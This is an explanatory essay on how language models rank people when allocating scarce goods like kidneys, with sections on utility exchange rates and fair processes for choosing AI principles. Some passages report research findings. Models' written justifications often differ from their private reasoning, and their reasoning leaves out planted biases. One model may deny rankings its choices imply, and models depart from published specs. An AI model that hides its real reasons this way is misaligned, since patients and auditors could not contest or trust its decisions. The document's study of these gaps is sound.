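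The researchers then tried to make four smaller open models choose more like people by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new examples. The examples came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The models trained on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and the researchers tested them on the last ten. The table gives the percentage of those test decisions that each model predicted correctly.

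| Model | No coin: before | No coin: after | With coin: before | With coin: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

The gains are large, but they are less impressive given the last row, where a decision tree that uses at most four yes-or-no questions about a pair of patients did about as well as the best language model. A hospital that wants to imitate the public's choices could use the tree and print it on a page so that patients could see its premises.

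Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 per cent of their flips were on pairs where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the pairs where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models were not told whose answer they were predicting and some people flip coins far more readily than others. Still, a hospital that sent a case to a committee whenever one of these models flipped a coin would refer many cases that people found clear and miss most of those they found hard.

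Showing a model 20 of one person's decisions, without fine-tuning, barely helped it predict that person's next 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5 to 57.2 per cent. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 76.6 per cent, so the examples contained usable information about the person.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a similar method to a much wider range of choices than kidney allocation. They presented models with two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or another, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and turned the answers into probabilities.

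To turn these probabilities into a ranking, they used a random-utility model, which assumes that the value a respondent gives to an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next. Outcome *x* has an average utility *μₓ* and a variance *σₓ²*, and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ²* + *σᵧ²*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the respondent should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit all the answers. The larger the model, the better this worked. The largest ones chose in a circle (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, *z* over *x*) less than 1 per cent of the time.

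To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each country that relates utility to the number of people saved, *N*:

utility = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

The exchange rate between two groups of people is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. In GPT-4o's choices, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. GPT-4o's choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If someone asks GPT-4o directly whether it ranks one country's people above another's, it may answer no.

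These rates carry more information than the weights from the kidney survey, which only reflected how many people preferred one patient to another. Here the number of lives varied, so a rate of ten to one estimates the point at which the model would choose each side equally often. But the estimate is very sensitive to *a*, which measures how much the number of lives affects the choice. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the gap between their *b* values divided by *a*. With a gap of 0.23, the rate is 1.26 to one if *a* is 1, but ten to one if *a* is 0.1. So a rate of ten to one could mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that it slightly favours one country and the number of lives hardly affects its choice.

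### What a neutral answer changes

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o ranked lives by country because it was forced to choose. On a four-point scale, which required it to favour one side, its answers produced a ranking of countries. When a five-point scale added a midpoint for valuing the lives equally, GPT-4o consistently chose the midpoint.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated a related worry, that the ranking depended on superficial features of the question. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the spelling, phrasing and labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The rankings barely changed, so they are not random noise. But none of these versions offered a neutral answer, so the checks do not meet the objection. (Wording does matter in other tests. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that models'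 answers to utilitarian dilemmas differed significantly between versions of the instructions, and it averages over six versions to correct for this.)

The two results are hard to reconcile with a single view about lives. Anyone who values all lives equally should save ten people rather than one, whatever their nationality. If a model selects the neutral answer in one format but implies in the other that one Japanese life is worth ten American ones, the format of the question helps determine which premise the model applies, and there is no settled exchange rate for an auditor to discover.

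An allocation system could have the same problem as the people who picked the lighter drinker only because they couldn't flip a coin. If software must return one name for every kidney, the model's tie-breaking tendencies would decide who gets it. A hospital would do better to allow other answers. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds two options to each dilemma, a compromise and a reframing of the problem. A committee can't split a kidney between patients, but it can draw lots or ask for another test.

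### Newer models and a missing motive

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The choices covered lives by religion and by country, animals by species, and political policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, and 93.4 per cent of those about countries, so coherent rankings were not limited to the models of 2024. But the new experiment also forced models to choose, so it does not answer the criticism about neutral options.

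Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether the rankings affect anything else a model does. They had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| What differed between the two entries | Which entry the judges were expected to prefer | How often they did |
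|---|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high or low | High | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort, or none | Plea | 76.8% |
| Writer called "world-class" or "skilled" | "World-class" | 61.2% |

Putting a highly ranked outcome at stake made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. The judges could detect better work, since a plea for effort raised the quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings do not work like human desires, and that an unpleasant ranking is not necessarily a safety problem.

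That may reassure someone who fears that a chatbot secretly pursues one nation's interests, but it does little to reassure a patient. An agency that asks a model which of two people should get a kidney is asking it to choose between outcomes, and the rankings do appear in that setting. The model doesn't need a motive to put one patient second. Zhou and Ackerman also cite other research from 2026 in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations, a task much closer to allocation than essay writing is. They did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

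Mazeika and colleagues propose correcting bad rankings by retraining a model to match the votes of a citizens' assembly. In their experiment this reduced political bias, and the effect carried over to new questions. But language models simulated the citizens, using profiles based on US census data. As tested, the method replaces one set of unwritten premises with a model's predictions of how people with those profiles would vote.

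### Whether the model's own reasons help

None of these experiments asked a model to explain its choice between lives. A patient could ask for an explanation, and a chatbot would give a fluent one. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested how well such explanations withstand questioning in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed solution. The dilemmas were not about organs, but each required a model to reach a verdict and defend it.

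Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers examined both that reasoning and the justification addressed to the reader for each dilemma. A judge, itself a language model, identified the type of argument in each text, using a catalogue by the philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors. Each type comes with standard critical questions, such as how likely the consequences are in an argument from consequences. The model answered the questions, and two judges scored whether its claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion.

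The models stayed on the subject and seldom made unreasonable claims. Of the scored defences, 18.2 per cent failed at least one criterion, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed in only 1 per cent of its defences. Most failures were due to hedging, in which a model under questioning added qualifications until its claims no longer supported its verdict, usually without withdrawing the verdict. Models contradicted or abandoned their argument outright in about 2 per cent of defences.

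It is debatable whether hedging should count as a failure, because a doctor who is asked a good question about a hard choice should sometimes become less certain. Henselmans and colleagues recognise this, and say they cannot tell from their scores whether a concession is justified or evasive. They would like future tests to give the model a role and responsibilities, and to let an affected person accept or reject its concessions.

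A more serious problem for patients is that the models' reasoning and justifications often used different types of argument. The two matched in only 58 to 80 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications. One judge did all the classifying, so some mismatches may be labelling errors, but random errors would not explain why arguments from consequences were twice as common in the justifications.

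Suppose a model's reasoning favours a patient because she has young children, but its letter to the losing patient says the other patient will live longer. The losing patient could spend months collecting evidence about life expectancy without changing the decision. For every model that allowed the comparison, the justifications were also slightly easier to attack than the reasoning. That would matter less if patients could read the reasoning, but GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning encrypted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied only summaries.

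Even a model's full reasoning may omit what decided the case. Henselmans and colleagues review experiments in which researchers planted a bias in the question, and the model's reasoning supported the biased answer without mentioning the bias. In another experiment, written reasoning became a less faithful guide to the answer as models became more capable. Other researchers found that the summaries companies provide can misrepresent the reasoning. Any of these problems could be present even when a model gets high marks for defending its verdict.

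An auditor can still use a model's stated reason to decide which fact to change when rerunning a case. If the stated reason for refusing a patient is life expectancy, the auditor can make the two patients' life expectancies equal and see whether the model still refuses that patient. The patient cannot run this test without the exact prompt, settings and model version, so a hospital would have to keep all three on record.

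### Where language models are in use

These experiments concern imaginary patients, and no official kidney policy ranks people by whether they have five drinks a day or two dependents. Real allocation also depends on tissue matching, travel and law, which the dilemmas leave out. The transplant scores, housing questionnaires and care budgets in earlier sections all use formulas or statistical models, and none uses a language model to choose between people. Dickerson and colleagues describe their study as a diagnosis of value judgements, not a test of clinical performance. Hosseini says in the Penn State release that the team does not want to encourage replacing professional judgement with AI.

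Language models have been used at an earlier stage, before patients join the transplant waiting list. Penn LDI's *Virtual Doctors and Kidney Transplantation* (2026) describes a "virtual nephrologist", an AI system that teaches patients with advanced kidney disease about transplants. After talking to it, patients reported stronger intentions to raise the subject with their doctor. The system doesn't rank patients, and many steps remain between intending to ask about a transplant and receiving one. But a patient who never asks may never join the list, so a system that encouraged some patients more than others could affect who gets a kidney without its influence appearing in any allocation score.

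Informal use is harder to trace. A doctor who asks a chatbot to summarise two patients' records, or to draft the case for one of them, still makes the decision, but the summary may mention one patient's drinking in the first line and leave out the other's children. Dickerson and colleagues warn that models can influence decisions in this way by directing attention and standardising the reasons people give. They recommend showing users several plausible recommendations with their frequencies, recording when a system declines to choose, and stating whose values it represents. A hospital that wants the frequencies to show its staff how far people disagree would have to ask people rather than run the model many times, because Llama 3.3 would choose the same patient almost every time in pairs that divide people.

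## Choosing principles for general-purpose models by a fair process

A patient could dispute a chatbot's priorities more easily if its developer had trained it to follow stated principles. But a general-purpose model may serve hospitals, landlords and schools in many countries, and the people it affects disagree about what those principles should be. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) proposes that developers choose the principles by a fair process whose results they could justify to everyone the system affects.

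### Why following the user is not enough

Researchers call an AI system "aligned" when it acts on the right goals or values, but they disagree about which those are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes a user's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests from values. Suppose a hospital manager asks a model which of two patients should get a kidney, and wants to favour the one who will be cheaper to treat afterwards. A model that carries out this intention serves the manager well but gives the other patient no reason to accept the result.

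Gabriel and Keeling make the same two objections to aligning AI with human intentions and to the popular formula that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. The first is that these standards are incomplete. Harmlessness does not determine which patient a model should choose when either choice leaves somebody without a kidney. The second is that they rest on the wrong kind of justification, because they ignore the need to justify a system to people who hold different values and have to live with its effects.

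A developer could try to include everyone by combining their preferences. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to support this. If *Uᵢ(x)* is the value of outcome *x* to person *i*, the system should maximise

*U(x)* = *w₁U₁(x)* + *w₂U₂(x)* + … + *wₙUₙ(x)*.

The theorem assumes that everyone's preferences are coherent, that people share factual beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever they all prefer. It does not determine the weights, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal.

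Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the sum of people's preferences as a target. Computing it requires a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's, which utility theory does not supply. Surveys can also measure the wrong thing. Most people might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that answer leaves out what the writers are owed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto, however large the majority against them.

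### Whose claims, and how strong

Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. People with different moral beliefs may already share some principles, such as basic human rights. They might agree on others behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their own position. Or they could combine their judgements by voting or a similar method.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the second method in five studies with 2,508 participants. In a game about harvesting trees, an AI helper could raise the group's total by working mainly in the richest fields, or it could help the players with the poorest ones. Participants who did not know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew, and were more likely to stand by that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference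 better than politics or attitudes to risk. The veil did not make opinion unanimous, so a developer who used it would still need a way to settle the remaining disagreement.

The process must also include people who never use the system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a good system as one that responds to the needs of both users and society, in line with principles that society has endorsed after fair deliberation. On this view, the patient who is not given the kidney has a claim even though only the manager used the system.

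*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, uses the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A hospital can't divide a kidney this way, but it can divide the chances of getting it. Suppose the need-heavy scores of A, B and C (0.68, 0.52 and 0.54) measure the strength of their claims. A proportional lottery would then give them chances of about 39, 30 and 31 per cent, whereas a ranking would give A the place for certain. The lottery does more to respect B's and C's claims, but someone still has to choose the weights that determine how strong each claim is.

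Gabriel and Keeling say that fair processes can generate a complete set of context-sensitive principles. In the abstract for an Oxford seminar, Gabriel (2025) promised only a "fuller" set. The weaker claim is easier to defend. A process that ends in a vote can settle questions that public reason leaves open, but only if participants vote on something as specific as how much weight to give waiting time. People who meet to choose principles for a chatbot are unlikely to vote on anything that specific.

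### What the affected parties would agree to

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate separate norms for each of AI's social roles. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, for example, and assistants should avoid harmful language. The parties would need to agree only on high-level requirements, which is easier than ranking every outcome. If they could not agree, developers could use norms that the parties would hypothetically have accepted, or each party could run its own system. Separate systems suit writing assistants, but they cannot allocate a flat that several applicants want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that disagreement is more dangerous when a system imposes serious burdens on others, and any system that allocates a contested resource does so.

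Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, explain how a model could work out a hypothetical agreement through "virtual bargaining". The model identifies the people a decision affects, estimates what each wants and simulates their negotiation. This takes a lot of computation, so the model should follow ready-made rules in ordinary cases and use virtual bargaining when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

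Levine and colleagues tested this on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it cannot be reached. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models prompted to think in terms of rules did badly on these cases. Models that simulated a bargain were almost always right but wrote the longest answers, and models that first chose between the two methods fell in between. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves. More importantly for scarce goods, the cases where the rule should be broken all have a solution that benefits everyone, which is not possible when two patients need the same kidney.

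Their formula for the ideal agreement shows why this matters. It multiplies together the amounts that each person gains compared with having no agreement, and picks the option with the largest product. If A, B and C compete for one kidney, two of them gain nothing, so the product is zero whoever wins. They could agree on a lottery instead. If *g* is what the kidney is worth to each person and *p* is that person's chance of getting it, the product is

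(*p*ᴀ*g*ᴀ) × (*p*ʙ*g*ʙ) × (*p*ᴄ*g*ᴄ).

This is largest when each chance is one third, whatever the three values of *g*. So the ideal bargain is an equal lottery, regardless of need or benefit.

With divisible goods, the formula can favour the rich. Suppose two patients must share ten hours of home care. Without an agreement, the richer one could buy four hours privately and the poorer one would get none. The product of their gains is largest when the richer patient gets seven hours and the poorer one three, because each then gets three hours more than they would without an agreement. Levine and colleagues say that most of their account would still hold under a different standard, such as terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, recommend a modified version that centres on impartial deliberation.

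Impartiality can make agreement possible again. Suppose two people know they will compete for a kidney, but do not know which of them would gain twelve years from it and which would gain four. A coin toss gives each an average of four years. Giving the kidney to the patient who would gain more raises that average to six, so both should prefer that rule. Once they learn how much each would gain, the patient with four years to gain will want the coin toss. A model that simulates their agreement has to place it before or after they learn this, and that choice is a value premise.

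### The objection that nobody was asked

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished justification that someone works out alone from justification addressed to the people affected, who can contest it. Henselmans and colleagues place virtual bargaining between the two. It is a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, because the model predicts people's counterarguments, whereas Habermas wanted an actual discussion with them.

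One reason to hold a real discussion is that the model may be wrong about what people would say. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six recent models the profiles of 640 imaginary South Koreans and had them answer eight policy questions from national surveys as each character. On average, the share of characters who took a given side differed from the real share by 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. On one question about work and family, every character that GPT-6-sol played took the same side, although real opinion split 61 to 39.

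GPT-6-sol's average error fell from 41 points with no profile to 30 when it was given a character's sex, age, education and region, but was no lower with a full life story (31 points). The model also did no better than chance at predicting which of two demographic groups would be more supportive. Simulating a meeting of patients could therefore give wrong estimates of both how many would object and who they would be.

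The researchers then had the characters debate in groups of six. The characters gave reasons and answered each other, and between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides. But in five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when no character could see what the others had said, so much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on anyone else's arguments.

Defenders of virtual bargaining can rightly reply that it aims to find what people would accept under fair conditions, which may differ from what a survey finds. But the model still has to start from people's real interests, and the liver patient who became too ill to work while waiting may care about something that nobody thought to include. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments, not to stand in for the public. Levine and colleagues also want real negotiation in new situations with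 many parties. A hospital could follow both suggestions by having a model draft objections to a proposed rule, then asking patients which ones matter and what is missing.

A real participant can also refuse. Even if a model predicted a patient's objections perfectly, the patient would have no power over the result.

### A constitution with public input

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help draft a version. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

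Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant or hateful statements, then favoured the remaining statements that had support across groups of people who tended to vote alike. Polis measures this support by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. If 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If 65 per cent of each group agree, it scores 0.42, although overall support is the same.

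About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each text. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's text showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

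The selection rule protects minorities from a bare majority, but it also removes the premises that an allocation system most needs. The organisers left out a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. That may be sensible for a chatbot that mostly answers questions, but a hospital with one kidney to allocate must decide who comes first. It would need a further step, such as a vote among the remaining options.

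The public also made only some of the decisions. Anthropic's team and its partner chose which country the participants came from, screened the statements and rewrote the successful ones as training instructions.

### What the companies' own texts say

Anthropic's staff wrote the longer constitution that the company published in January 2026. It asks Claude to weigh many values, including individual autonomy, equal and fair treatment, and the protection of vulnerable groups, but does not rank them. It recommends acting in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, and mentions the veil of ignorance as an aid to judgement. It also asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its opinions on them.

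In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for ChatGPT, OpenAI asks its models to treat similar cases alike. Where standards of fairness vary, they should follow local law and prevailing values, and generally respect lawful instructions from the business using them. They should usually present competing views on moral questions without taking sides, except when a view conflicts with fundamental human rights.

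Under either of these texts, a model should not allocate goods in certain ways, such as by ranking patients by race. But neither specifies whether the sickest patient should come before the one with most to gain, or how much waiting should count. If a student asks which principle is right, the model can reasonably stay neutral and explain both. When a hospital asks it to name one patient, it has to apply some principle, propose a lottery or decline to choose.

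A company may be right to leave these questions open, since a developer in California has little authority over how kidneys are allocated in Leeds. The hospital or the national transplant service could then supply the rule. The danger is that nobody does, and the model applies whatever priorities it learned in training.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, criticise both companies' approach for a related reason. They argue that plain text does not represent how values support or limit one another, so developers depend on the model to work that out and have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations. They propose more structured models that include the reasons behind values, but concede that this work is still mostly theoretical.

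### When the model departs from the text

OPTN's published weights for donor lungs directly determine how patients rank, but a published constitution only guides a model's training, and the model's behaviour may not match it. Readers can therefore learn from the text what the company wants, but not which premises the model uses.

Part of the gap comes from annotators, the people or systems that evaluate a model's answers during training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares them to judges who apply abstract laws. When two principles conflict, as when a frank answer would make a patient more anxious, the annotator decides which matters more, usually without review. The paper proposes ways to measure this discretion and warns of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles creates a false sense of ethical compliance.

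Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of training comparisons. Razeghi also shows that an auditor who tests a model on a fixed set of answers may miss the resulting problems if the model answers differently in use. A hospital would therefore need to examine the answers its own staff receive from the model.

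There is direct evidence that models depart from published texts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set legitimate values against each other and put them to twelve leading models. The answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Where the models disagreed most, OpenAI's models also violated the Model Spec much more often. Allocating scarce goods normally involves such conflicts, so the texts are probably least reliable there as a guide to what models do. A model that defends an answer well may still not keep to it. Henselmans and colleagues cite a companion study in which the models that had defended their verdicts well failed tests of coherence when they made moral decisions as agents.

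Publishing principles is useful even when a model does not follow them. If a company promises equal treatment and a test finds that its model favours one nationality, critics can hold the company to its own standard without first winning an argument about justice. They could not do this with the age and drinking priorities in the kidney experiments, because no published principle covers them. A company could partly address this by publishing its models' results on such tests alongside its principles.

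A fair process for choosing principles would not solve this problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces misalignment to objectives, information and principals (the people on whose behalf a system acts). Patients and a hospital could agree on the objective and still be unable to tell whether the model pursues it.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues for putting less effort into involving the public in training and more into making AI accountable to the people it affects. Its example is the unelected public health official. People can accept the official's decisions because elected bodies oversee the institution and the official can give reasons that people can contest. For kidney allocation, this would mean that a public body sets the rule, a hospital answers for each decision, and patients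 can appeal. A language model could help explain the rule or check a record against it, but the hospital should accept the model's ranking only if the hospital could defend it under the rule.
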